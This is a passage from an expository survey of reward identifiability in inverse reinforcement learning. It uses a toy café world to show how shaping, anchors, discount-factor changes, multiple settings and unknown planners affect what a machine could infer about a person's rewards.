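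The usual assumption is that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random draws. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks have mean zero and unit scale, this model has the same action values, policy and distribution of everything a watcher can record as maximum causal entropy with an entropy weight of 1. The model also gives an ordinary reason for the appeal of the street with three cafés. The best of the three on a given day is worth 1.90 on average, because one of them will often suit the person's mood.

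So the watcher cannot tell whether a person likes unpredictability or has private reasons that vary from day to day. Rawat and Rust find the private reasons more plausible, since it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They do mention one rationale, from Matějka and McKay (2015), who showed that softmax choices can arise when getting information about the options takes effort. But that model covers a single choice, and extending it to sequences would mean modelling how the person learns. Independent Gumbel shocks are also assumed for convenience. Normally distributed shocks would be a natural alternative, but they give no simple formula, and the value gaps inferred from the same choice frequencies would be somewhat different.

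Hotz and Miller (1993) recovered differences in value from choice probabilities, which is the log-ratio step above. Their method estimates the probabilities from data first, without solving the person's planning problem again for every candidate reward function. Rawat and Rust cite Hotz and Miller, along with Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), for the result that a policy does not determine the rewards without further restrictions. Economists thus found this ambiguity in noisy choices well before IRL researchers described it in full.

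### Setting one reward to zero

Economists usually get a unique answer by *normalisation*. In each state they choose one action, the *anchor action*, and assume they know its reward, most often by setting it to zero. This supplies the |S| missing facts. In Cao and colleagues' formula, the left-hand side is now known for each anchor action, which gives |S| linear equations for the |S| unknown values v(s). Because the discount factor is below 1, these equations have exactly one solution, and the formula then gives the other rewards.

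The result depends on the anchors. Suppose an economist sees the policy that sets out from home 67% of the time and stays in the café 84% of the time, and sets the rewards for staying at home and for leaving the café to zero. The equation for home is 0 = −1.09 + v − 0.9v, so home is worth 10.9. The café is worth 11.7, and the rewards are 1 for staying there and 0 for walking there. These are the café-lover's true rewards, because the economist happened to choose two steps whose true reward is zero.

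Another economist might anchor the steps the person usually takes, going to the café and staying there. The same calculation then gives −0.9 for staying at home and −1.9 for leaving the café. According to these rewards, the person gets nothing from the café and only dislikes being elsewhere. Both economists fit the behaviour perfectly, and more data of the same kind would never show that one of them is wrong. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason, and warn that predictions for changed circumstances may fail along with it. (Observing the person under another discount factor or in a different environment can supply some of the missing facts without an anchor.)

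Some anchors have better support than others. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people who read serialised fiction chapter by chapter and can quit at any point. They set the reward for quitting to zero, with no reward afterwards, and estimated the reward for reading each chapter. It is reasonable to assume that a story gives readers no further pleasure once they quit. But using zero at every chapter also assumes that quitting at a cliffhanger feels no worse than quitting during a dull stretch. If it does feel worse, the estimated reward for reading the chapter will include some of the reader's reluctance to quit.

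Newer methods have changed how the reward is computed more than what has to be assumed. GLADIUS, a 2025 method by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues, uses neural networks and needs no model of the environment's rules, but it still requires an anchor action. Van der Laan and colleagues (2026) proved that knowing one policy whose expected reward is zero in every state is enough. An anchor action is the special case where that policy always takes the same action in a given state. The more general condition may be easier to defend when no single action has an obvious value, but it also has to come from outside the data.

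Another restriction is that rewards depend only on the state, as Ng and Russell assumed in their simplest version. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Fu and colleagues (2018) that, when moves never fail, a method that uses this assumption can recover the rewards up to an added constant. Unlike an anchor, the assumption can conflict with the data. In the café world, going to the café and staying there both lead to the café, while leaving the café and staying at home both lead home. If rewards depended only on place, a noisy person would therefore set out from home exactly as often as they stay in the café. The house-hater makes each choice 71% of the time, and the watcher can correctly infer that a step in the café is worth 1 more than a step at home. The café-lover's rates differ, at 71% and 87%, which rules out the assumption.

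## When does the remaining ambiguity change what a machine would do?

A machine that has learned the wrong reward function may still do exactly what the person would want, depending on what it uses the reward function for. Skalse and Abate say that a use *tolerates* the ambiguity if any two reward functions that the data cannot separate give the same result in that use. The same data can be good enough for planning somebody's walk to the café but useless for judging how miserable they are at home.

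### Acting where the person was watched

In the easiest case, the person's choices are noisy in the way the watcher assumes, and the machine acts in the same environment with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate's Corollary 48 then guarantees that all compatible reward functions rank all policies alike, so the machine can use any of them to find the best policy, or the best of those it can carry out. For example, a machine acting for a café-lover who starts at home may have to choose between never moving and always moving. Under the true rewards, both policies are worth 0. Under the shaped rewards, each round trip gives a reward of −9 and then 10 one step later, which is worth 9 after discounting, so both policies are again worth 0.

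Perfectly rational behaviour gives a weaker guarantee. A machine can safely follow the observed policy if that option is available. If it must choose between never moving and always moving, it may choose wrongly, because the person who loves the café and the person who hates the house rank those two policies differently.

The Google Maps study that Rawat and Rust cite, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), shows that a reward function can be useful without being unique. Barnes and colleagues modelled the world's roads as an environment with 200 million states, and noted that many reward functions fit the same trips. Their baseline ranked routes by travel time plus hand-set penalties, and its top route matched the driver's route exactly on 42.8% of trips. The learned rewards raised that to 49.6%. They also compared several kinds of reward function in a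 smaller set of cities, where quite different ones predicted routes about equally well. A sparse linear one matched 49.2% of drives, and one that added a neural network, fitted with a different algorithm, matched 50.3%.

The learned rewards also worked for every destination, although each destination is, strictly speaking, a new environment. Potential shaping can't interfere with this, because without discounting, as in this study, it changes the total reward of every route between the same two places by the same amount. But the roads and their rules stayed the same throughout, so the study doesn't test what happens when those change.

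### A less patient machine

The shaped café rewards are 2 for staying in the café, −9 for walking there, 10 for leaving and 0 for staying at home. With a discount factor of 0.9, they lead to the same choices as the true rewards, which are 1 for staying in the café and 0 for everything else. Now suppose an engineer gives the machine a discount factor of 0.5:

| Plan | Value under the true rewards | Value under the shaped rewards |
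|---|---|---|
| from the café, stay there for ever | 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 | 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 |
| from the café, leave and stay at home | 0 | 10 |
| from home, go to the café and stay there | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | −9 + 0.5 × 4 = −7 |
| from home, stay there for ever | 0 | 0 |

Under the true rewards, the best policy is still to go to the café and stay there. Under the shaped rewards, it is to leave the café and stay at home. Going to the café to collect the 10 for leaving gives a negative total, since −9 + 0.5 × 10 = −4.

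The shaping was harmless before because an immediate penalty of 9 exactly offset a gain of 10 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later gain is worth only 5, so the shaping has the same effect as subtracting 4 from the true reward for every step that ends in the café.

A smaller change in the discount factor has less effect. At 0.85 the charge is only 0.5, and the machine still sends the person to the café. The decision at home changes only below about 0.82. But other compatible reward functions are more sensitive. A potential of −200 in the café gives rewards of 21 for staying, −180 for walking there and 200 for leaving. These fit the behaviour just as well at 0.9, yet at 0.89 staying in the café for ever is worth 21/0.11, or about 191, so leaving for 200 is better. Going back would bring a reward of −180, and the 200 for leaving again would be worth only 178 after discounting,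 so lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 reverses the whole policy.

### A walk that sometimes fails

The machine may instead keep the discount factor but face different transition probabilities. Suppose the watcher saw the person only in fair weather, when every walk to the café succeeded. The person never set out and ended up back at home, so by next-state redistribution that transition can carry any reward. Then a storm comes, and one outward walk in four ends back at home.

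If the true reward for a failed walk is 0, the person should keep trying. Setting out is worth 6.75 from the chance of arriving, plus the value of being able to try again, for a total of about 8.7. But a reward of −30 for a failed walk fits the fair-weather behaviour equally well. Each attempt then carries an expected penalty of 7.5, which outweighs the 6.75, so the machine would keep the person at home. A reward of +30 fits too, and the machine would then make the person leave the café in order to set out again and perhaps fail.

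Restricting rewards to states and actions rules out a separate reward for failing, but it doesn't remove the problem. The shaped rewards subtract 9 for setting out, whether or not the person arrives. Under these rewards, being in the café is worth 20, or 18 from one step away. If the walk succeeds less than half the time, the expected gain is below 9, so the machine stays at home. Under the true rewards, it would set out if there were any chance of arriving.

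### How far apart compatible reward functions can be

Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the environment's rules or the discount factor can make the remaining ambiguity affect what a machine would do. Their Theorem 52 shows that if the rules change in even one state, some reward functions that fit the same behaviour have different optimal policies in the new environment. This holds for every behavioural model that next-state redistribution leaves unchanged, including perfect rationality and both models of noise. Theorem 54 gives the same result for a change in the discount factor, under any model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, provided that in at least one state the choice of action affects what happens next.

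Theorems 53 and 55 measure how large the disagreement can be, using a distance between reward functions that depends on the environment where the machine will act. To calculate it, we first remove from each reward function whatever shaping and redistribution could have added in that environment. We then rescale what remains to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between the two results. The distance ranges from 0, when both reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders, so that the best policy under one is the worst under the other. A small distance limits how much a machine can lose by following the wrong reward function.

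Theorem 53 applies to changed rules and Theorem 55 to a changed discount factor. In both cases, whatever policy the watcher saw, some pairs of compatible reward functions are at a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to 1.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands one square to the right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these landings, and another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both give the mirror-image leftward landings the same rewards with the signs reversed, an agent on the slippery grid behaves identically under the two. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

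All four theorems describe the worst cases in the compatible set. They don't show whether, or how often, a learning algorithm would choose such a reward function. The reversals after small changes also required large rewards that happened to cancel in the original environment. Reversing the policy at 0.89 required a reward of 200 for leaving the café. If only one walk in a thousand failed, keeping the person at home would require a penalty of about 9,000 for failing. A watcher who knew that no reward was larger than 10 in absolute value could rule out both reward functions.

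Skalse and Abate suggest asking how likely the learned reward function is to be close to the true one, given a distribution of true reward functions and a bias built into the algorithm. They leave most of that analysis to future work. In the café world with rewards on states and actions, only one reward function compatible with the noisy café-lover's behaviour has a single non-zero value, and it is the true one. An algorithm biased towards sparse rewards would therefore find it, but the behaviour gives no evidence that people's rewards are sparse.

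### Predictions that don't need the true reward

Economists call a prediction about untried circumstances a *counterfactual*. Rawat and Rust name such predictions as a main purpose of their field, along with working out who would gain or lose. Some counterfactuals are the same for every compatible reward function, so they need no further information about the person. One example is predicting what a noisy person would do if an option were removed. If a café stops selling a drink, every policy still open to the customer was available before, and the watcher already knew how to rank it.

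Adding a known amount to known rewards is also safe. Suppose the café starts charging 0.5 for each step of sitting there. Under the true rewards, the reward for staying falls from 1 to 0.5, and the value of sitting there for ever falls from 10 to 5. Under the shaped rewards, the reward falls from 2 to 1.5 and the value from 20 to 15. Going to the café and staying is still best under both, and the charge lowers the value for someone already there by 5 in each case. The same is true of a tax of known size, provided the watcher knows how much reward the person attaches to money.

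A proportional change is different. Suppose the café gets worse, and sitting there is worth a quarter of what it was. Under the true rewards, the person gets 0.25 per step and should still go. Under the shaped rewards, staying at the café is now worth 0.5 per step, or 5 for ever, while leaving is still worth 10. A machine using the shaped rewards would keep the person at home, because reducing the reward to a quarter takes 1.5 from the shaped reward of 2 but only 0.75 from the true reward of 1.

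*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for whether a prediction carries over to a new environment. The test applies to noisy agents who share one reward function and act in different environments. Every reward function compatible with their behaviour leads to the right policy in the new environment if and only if watching an agent there would not rule out any more of these functions. If the environments' rules and discount factors are known, a computer can check this by comparing the ranks of two matrices. The ranks count the independent constraints that the observations impose.

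In one simulation, an agent moves across a grid while the wind pushes it. The agent can't change the wind, so its behaviour never fully reveals how much it likes a north wind for its own sake, however many environments the observer sees. A machine can't change the wind either, so this ambiguity doesn't affect what it should do. Once the observer had seen four agents, each under a different wind pattern, further agents added no information, and the learned rewards gave the right policy under a new pattern.

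The same test succeeded in a simulated model of a firm that invests under random changes in productivity. Observing the firm with the size of these changes set at 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict its behaviour at 0.6, but not to identify its reward function.

### Choosing one reward function before the move

When compatible reward functions imply different behaviour in the new environment, a researcher can still choose one by assumption and transfer it. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for changes in the rules, the discount factor and the amount of noise. They first normalise the reward, much as economists do with an anchor action, which leaves a single reward function to estimate. They then estimate that function and plan with it jointly, because errors in a separate estimation step would pass directly into the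 planning. Solving both together cancels the leading effect of one source of error, and they prove bounds on how much the resulting policy can lose. They tested the method in a simulator of sepsis treatment.

Those bounds hold only under that assumption. If a researcher sets the reward for staying at home to 0 but the reward for leaving the café to 10, the method converges on the shaped rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5 and little noise, it would then nearly always send the person home. A researcher using a transfer method of this kind therefore needs some reason to trust the reward function it carries over. The same applies to the earlier work by Fu and colleagues (2018) and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), which Hao and colleagues cite.

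### Acting when the candidates disagree

A machine may have to act without more data or a trustworthy assumption. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish several ways to do this. Many methods pick any compatible reward function and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli call this best-case reasoning because it works well only if the pick is right. Other methods guard against the worst case or do as well as possible on average.

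The person at the café counter shows the difference. Suppose this customer is perfectly rational and always takes the first of three drinks, but today it has run out. A machine has to serve the second, the third or nothing, and nothing is worth 0. To keep the example small, suppose only two sets of values are possible, one for a customer allergic to the third drink and one for a customer allergic to the second. The table gives the loss compared with the best remaining choice:

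| The machine serves | Loss if the values are (1, 0.9, −100) | Loss if the values are (1, −100, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| the second drink | 0 | 100.9 |
| the third drink | 100.9 | 0 |
| nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A best-case method picks one row of values and serves a drink that may be the dangerous one. A worst-case method serves nothing, because 0.9 is the smallest loss it can guarantee. An average-case method also serves nothing if it assigns both possibilities equal probability, since each drink is then worth −49.55 on average. But if it assigns a probability of only one in a thousand to the customer being allergic to the second drink, that drink is worth about 0.8 on average and the method serves it, while the worst-case method still serves nothing.

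A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward function. The machine can therefore find the *centroid*, the average of a bounded part of the compatible set, and plan with that single reward function. Lazzati and Metelli derive a formula for the centroid.

The average depends on the probability the machine initially assigns to each reward function. A common choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies over others. In the café world with a discount factor of 0.9, about 29% of such reward functions make it best to keep moving, while about 3% make it best to stay put everywhere, which is optimal only if the two places are almost equally good. They therefore propose starting assumptions that make every policy equally likely.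 This removes the accidental bias, but it's still a default rather than evidence about the person.

The worst-case method also needs limits on the rewards, because without them every choice would be disastrous under some compatible reward function. On the stormy day, suppose the reward for a failed walk lies between −30 and 0. Staying at home could lose 8.7, while continuing to set out could lose only about 1, so the machine should send the person out. If the reward could be as low as −100, setting out could lose 23.5, and the machine should keep the person at home.

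In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli extend the worst-case approach to other uses of a reward function. If the goal is to output a reward function, the safest answer may be incompatible with the behaviour, just as the point that minimises the longest trip to any of several towns may lie outside all of them. They call the smallest loss that a machine can guarantee the *uninformativeness* of the data for a given use. At the counter, it is 0.9 if the machine may serve nothing. If the machine has to serve one of the two drinks, the best it can do is toss a coin, and the guaranteed loss rises to about 50. They advise collecting more feedback when the loss is that large, and accepting a weaker guarantee only if no more feedback is available.

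## Can watching the person in more settings remove the ambiguity?

A single policy leaves the reward function ambiguous because the value of an action combines an immediate reward with expected later ones, and the watcher sees only the combination. A second setting can separate the two if it changes the person's prospects but not their rewards. Suppose a noisy café-goer becomes less patient, with their discount factor falling from 0.9 to 0.5. They enjoy sitting in the café as much as before, but sitting there later counts for less, so any change in their choices must come from the future part of the values.

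Cao and colleagues showed that with one noisy policy, the watcher can pick any value v(s) for each state and still find rewards that fit. With two policies, the watcher needs two sets of values that lead to the same rewards, which gives one equation for each pair of state and action.

### The café at two discount factors

Take the café-lover under maximum causal entropy at temperature 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, this person sets out from home 67% of the time and stays in the café 84% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same rewards give 59% and 79%. The watcher knows these frequencies but not the rewards. Let h and c be the unknown values of home and the café at 0.9, and h′ and c′ the unknown values at 0.5. Cao and colleagues' formula then gives two expressions for the reward of each step:

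| Step | Reward, from the behaviour at 0.9 | Reward, from the behaviour at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| stay at home | −1.09 + 0.1h | −0.88 + 0.5h′ |
| stay in the café | −0.17 + 0.1c | −0.23 + 0.5c′ |
| go to the café | −0.41 + h − 0.9c | −0.53 + h′ − 0.5c′ |
| leave the café | −1.86 + c − 0.9h | −1.58 + c′ − 0.5h′ |

The two expressions in each row must be equal. The first row gives h′ = 0.2h − 0.42, and the second gives c′ = 0.2c + 0.12. Substituting both into the third row gives c − h = 0.76. The fourth row gives the same equation, so only three of the four equations are independent. The rewards are therefore determined only up to an added constant. For example, raising h and c by 10 and h′ and c′ by 2 still satisfies every row and adds 1 to every reward.

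The shaped rewards fitted the behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9 perfectly, but they are now ruled out because they require c − h to be 10.8. Under these rewards, a person with a discount factor of 0.5 would set out from home 2% of the time and stay in the café 5% of the time.

An experimenter can't easily make somebody less patient, but could end the outing at random. If every step has a four-in-nine chance of being the last, whatever the person does, then a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. The equations also have rank three if the weather changes so that one outward walk in four fails and the discount factor stays at 0.9, provided that the reward for setting out doesn't depend on whether the person arrives.

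### When two settings are enough

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two noisy people who share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in their environments' rules. If the two settings differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to an added constant. In a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions, rewards fitted to one policy, with a discount factor of 0.95, reproduced that policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When the researchers added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, they consistently recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

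Cao and colleagues define "differ enough" by a condition on all possible pairs of value functions, which is awkward to check. Rolland and colleagues turn this condition into a calculation of the rank of a matrix, which has a row for every state and action and a column for each of the 2|S| unknown values. The watcher can identify the reward function up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1, which is 3 in the café world. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, the rank was always the required 35. It was also high enough in a grid of 100 squares where the agent sometimes slipped, both when the second agent slipped less often and when it differed only in its discount factor.

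The condition is harder to meet than random environments suggest. Suppose day and night alternate in the café world, one step each, so that there are four states: home by day, home by night, café by day and café by night. People can choose where to be but not when night falls. Two people who differ only in that one hates the dark, wherever they are, and the other doesn't mind it will behave identically at every discount factor, because neither can avoid it. The condition therefore fails, with a rank of 6 instead of the required 7.

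Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever part of the state changes regardless of what the person does, observing more people or environments cannot identify the reward function, even if that part of the state follows different rules in each. The wind in their grid simulation was one example, and the ambiguity there was harmless. But whether a person dislikes the dark would matter if a machine could put up street lamps.

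Two settings can also meet the condition and still be too similar to be useful. In the café world, if the watcher solves the first three rows, a 1% error in measuring how often the less patient person stays in the café shifts the calculated value of c − h by about 0.01. If the second discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the same error would shift it by 0.89, more than the true value of 0.76. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity, which matters because watchers always estimate policies from limited data.

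Errors in the estimated transition probabilities cause a related problem. Two noisy estimates of the same environment look like two slightly different environments, so a naive calculation may find full rank when the true system lacks it. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the calculated system to be further from losing a rank than these errors could explain.

### Letting the learner choose the settings

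These results depend on noise in the person's choices. If the person is perfectly rational, a second setting gives the watcher more inequalities rather than equations, and the watcher may already have had them. For example, the café-lover and the house-hater both go to the café and stay there at a discount factor of 0.5, just as they do at 0.9. But a learner who can design the settings can choose ones where such people would behave differently. The person still ignores the learner and does whatever is best for them in each setting, so the teaching value comes entirely from how the settings are designed.

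Amin and Singh give an algorithm for a learner with full control over the environment's rules, when each state has a single reward. It starts with a knockout tournament. The learner pairs up the states and lets the person either stay put or switch to the paired state, revealing which of the two they prefer. The learner can test all the pairs at once in a single environment, so it can find the best of d states in about log₂ d rounds. A similar tournament finds the worst.

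The learner then uses lotteries to place every other state between these two. Suppose the café is worth 1, home 0 and the park 0.9. In the park, the person can stay for ever or accept a lottery that sends them permanently to the café or home. They refuse the lottery when the chance of the café is 50%, 75% or 87.5%, and accept it at 93.75%. After these four environments, the learner knows that the park is worth between 0.875 and 0.9375, and each further environment halves the interval. The learner can run the searches for different states in parallel, so it could find the rewards of a hundred states to within 0.01 in about twenty environments, up to scale and an added constant.

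Each of those twenty observations is a complete policy, so the learner has to know what the person would do in all hundred places. Amin and Singh acknowledge that the power the learner needs over the environment is also unrealistic. They therefore consider a learner that chooses from a fixed collection of environments, picking each one to rule out as many reward functions as it can. This needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible plan. They tested it on mazes with a hundred squares, where the learner could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. When the learner saw only one maze, its largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even with the best of the many variants they tried.

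A learner can also change part of the person's reward instead of where the person can go. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into a known part specific to the task and an unknown part that the person brings to every task. In their example of parking a car, the unknown part includes courtesy to other drivers. If the learner can choose both the task reward and the environment, it can search for each state's unknown reward by adjusting the task reward. It might set a penalty of 0.5 for every step in the café. If the person still prefers the café to home, the café is worth at least 0.5 more to them than home, and the learner raises the penalty.

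Finding every reward to within ε this way takes on the order of log(1/ε) tasks, however many states there are. With rewards between −1 and 1, eight tasks give a precision of 0.01. Unlike the lotteries, this method also reveals the scale of the person's rewards, because it measures them against the charge. But the learner must know what the charge is worth to the person, since otherwise somebody who hardly cares about money would seem to love the café.

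If the machine doesn't choose the tasks, there is no such guarantee. The same task might come up every day, and the machine would copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more. Amin and colleagues limit the number of mistakes instead. For each task, the machine proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal is a mistake, meaning that it would lose more than ε. The machine keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward function and acts on the reward function at its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the machine draws a smaller ellipsoid around the remaining half.

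The number of mistakes is at most on the order of d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown rewards and ε is the tolerance. For ten unknown rewards and a tolerance of 0.1, the explicit bound is about 1,065 mistakes. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. The person also has to judge the machine's proposals, so they are not acting in isolation. In a version where the person shows single runs instead of whole policies, they start from the state where the machine went wrong, since a run from the beginning might never reach it.

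### Assumptions that can replace a second setting

Restricting the form of the reward function removes free parameters in much the same way as adding settings. The simplest restriction is that rewards depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues, refining a result by Fu and colleagues, show when this restriction identifies the rewards of a person whose choices are noisy, up to a constant. They call two states linked if the person could move to either from the same state, which may be one of the two. The person's choices there show how much more they value one than the other. If moves never fail, the rewards can be identified up to a constant exactly when a chain of links connects all the states.

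In the café world, home and the café are linked because a person in either place can choose between them. In the world with days and nights, nobody can choose between a day state and a night state, so the assumption leaves the same ambiguity about the dark. This is expected, since Rolland and colleagues point out that the condition is the same as the one for observing two discount factors in one environment. The assumption can also be false, as it is for the café-lover.

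A deadline helps if the rewards stay the same until it arrives. Suppose every outing lasts two steps and nothing afterwards matters. On the last step, a noisy café-lover considers only the immediate reward. At home they move half the time, because both actions are worth 0, and in the café they stay 73% of the time. On the first step, with a discount factor of 0.9, they set out from home 64% of the time. The increase from 50% to 64% can only come from what they expect on the last step, and it implies that spending that step in the café is worth 0.62 more than spending it at home. A single unchanging policy does not reveal this difference between states.

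Kim and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2021 for environments without chance, and Cao and colleagues extended it to environments with chance and to any known reward at the end. The outing must be long enough for the person to reach every state, and their possible routes must differ enough in how long they spend in each. The method fails again in the day-and-night world, because the number of steps taken determines whether it is dark. It also fails if the café has a happy hour, so that its reward changes with time, or if the person cares about being home at the end and the watcher doesn't know it. The watcher also needs records of many outings, because one long record no longer shows the same decision repeatedly.

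Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, allow the rewards to change over time but assume they rarely do. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period as far back as a single reward function can explain the behaviour before starting a new period. They prove that it finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes. That explanation may still be wrong, because a person's tastes may change more often than the behaviour requires, and different reward functions may explain the behaviour with equally few changes.

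In a test on a grid of 25 squares, with 50 time steps and five changes of reward, the algorithm found all five changes when given the exact policy. It also found all five from 8 million recorded runs, but averaged 3.5 from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. With less data, more explanations fit, including simpler ones, and the algorithm selects the simpler ones.

Another approach assumes that all the rewards are combinations of a few features. Shehab and colleagues search for the smallest number of features that fits, using an approximation because the exact problem is too hard. In their test, the true rewards had two features, one for home and one for water. When the researchers added barriers or sticky squares to the grid, the recovered rewards worked nearly as well as the true ones. Someone with many unrelated tastes would not fit this assumption.

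A watcher who knows the reward's features in advance can identify the reward even when the person can't influence some variables. Rolland and colleagues' simulated firm can't control its productivity, so watching it under two sets of conditions gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed. They then assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. This let them identify all three weights exactly, with no constant left undetermined, because no combination of the three features is the same in every situation. But knowledge of the features comes from economics and accounting, not from the firm's behaviour.

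### What a passive observer cannot arrange

The results for several settings assume that the person has the same reward function in all of them, and a watcher can fail to notice when this is false. Suppose the café-lover also gets 1 for arriving at the café and −3 for having to turn back. Setting out then earns 1 in fair weather, but 0 on average in the storm, when one walk in four fails. A watcher who assumes that setting out always earns the same will still find rewards that fit both policies exactly: −3 for setting out, 1.44 for staying in the café, 4.44 for leaving and 0 for staying at home.

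These rewards fit both policies perfectly but are wrong. A machine that used them with a discount factor of 0.5 would take the person out of the café and keep them at home. The fourth equation, which was redundant in the first example, would reveal some inconsistencies between settings, but not this one. Watching the person at two discount factors in the same weather would avoid the error, but it would not show how much they mind turning back.

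Most natural variation has the same weakness. A watcher who compares people in two towns has to assume that they want the same things, although some may have moved because they want different things. Rolland and colleagues suggest instead following one person whose surroundings change over time. This works only if the person's tastes stay the same and the person adapts to each change, since somebody who still takes the old route out of habit is not yet acting on their rewards in the new environment.

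The watcher must also know how the person turns rewards into choices. Even under the noisy models, watching the person in a second setting doesn't separate the temperature from the scale of the rewards. If the whole planner is unknown, including any biases, watching them in more settings doesn't resolve the ambiguity either.

Finally, solving the equations requires the frequency of every action in every state. Some actions may never appear in a finite record, so the watcher can put only an upper limit on their value, as with the third drink at the café counter. For places the person never visited, Amin and Singh accept any reward function that fits some possible behaviour there, which enlarges the set of candidates.

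More settings don't necessarily fill these gaps, because people tend to avoid the same things everywhere. Someone who is afraid of dogs may walk around the park in every town they live in. Records from ten towns would then show ten different routes but no visits to a park, and the watcher could not tell whether the person would give up a little or a great deal to stay out. A learner who could close the route around the park would find out more by seeing whether the person crossed the park or stayed at home.

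## What if the person's rationality and beliefs are unknown?

All the results so far assume that the watcher knows whether the person chooses perfectly or makes mistakes at rates that follow a known formula. Real people also err in systematic ways that neither model describes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline anyway. Most of us would say that the student underestimated the work, but the missed deadline is also consistent with a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A watcher who attributed the behaviour entirely to short-sightedness might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine that acted on this might delete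 the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

### A planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term *planner* for the way a person turns a reward function into a policy, including any biases. A planner p is a behavioural model that the watcher does not know, and it may be any function from reward functions to policies. The watcher knows the person's policy π completely and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π, where R is a reward function.

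They prove (Theorem 1) that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The café-goer's behaviour is therefore consistent with loving the café, hating it or being completely indifferent to it. A full record of that behaviour would at least show that the café was no worse than home if we knew the person was perfectly rational, but it shows nothing about the reward function when the planner is unknown.

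Armstrong and Mindermann single out three compatible pairs that they call degenerate. For the person who goes to the café and stays there, the pairs are:

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going to the café and for staying there, 0 for everything else | copy the person |
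| anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going to the café and for staying there, 0 for everything else | take the person home and keep them there |
| indifferent: returns the observed policy for any reward | 0 for everything | anything at all |

Each pair predicts every step the person takes. The greedy pair's reward function rewards whatever the person did, so on this account the person never makes a mistake. That may be true of someone sitting happily in a café, but Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A machine with this kind of reward function would keep giving that person cigarettes. On the anti-greedy account, the café-goer loses 1 at every step and could not do worse.

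### The cost of guessing wrong

A machine acting for this person must choose a policy without knowing which pair is right. The *regret* of a policy is the value lost by following it instead of the best policy for the true reward function. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied machines whose reward signal may be wrong, for instance because of a sensory error. Armstrong and Mindermann extend one of their results to unknown planners. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible for any policy and any reward function.

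The half comes from comparing a reward function with its negative. For the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, the value of the machine's policy lies somewhere in that gap. If this reward function is the true one, the machine loses the distance from that value to the top. If the negative is true, the best and worst policies swap, and the machine loses the distance to the bottom. The two distances add up to the whole gap, so one of them must be at least half of it.

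In the café world, with rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a start at home, the widest gap is 20. Every policy therefore risks a regret of at least 10. Copying the person risks the full 20, because their reward may be −1 for going to the café and for each step spent sitting there, and 1 for each step spent at home. This is a worst case over all reward functions, including implausible ones, and does not measure how likely the loss is.

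Watching the person in more environments helps a lot when the planner is known, but it does not help here. Compare a perfectly rational person who has the reward function R with an anti-rational person who has −R and always picks the policy with the lowest total. The policy with the lowest total of −R has the highest total of R, so the two behave identically in every possible environment. If the café closed, both would go to the park. Amin and Singh's tournament would rank every place correctly for the rational person and in reverse order for the anti-rational one.

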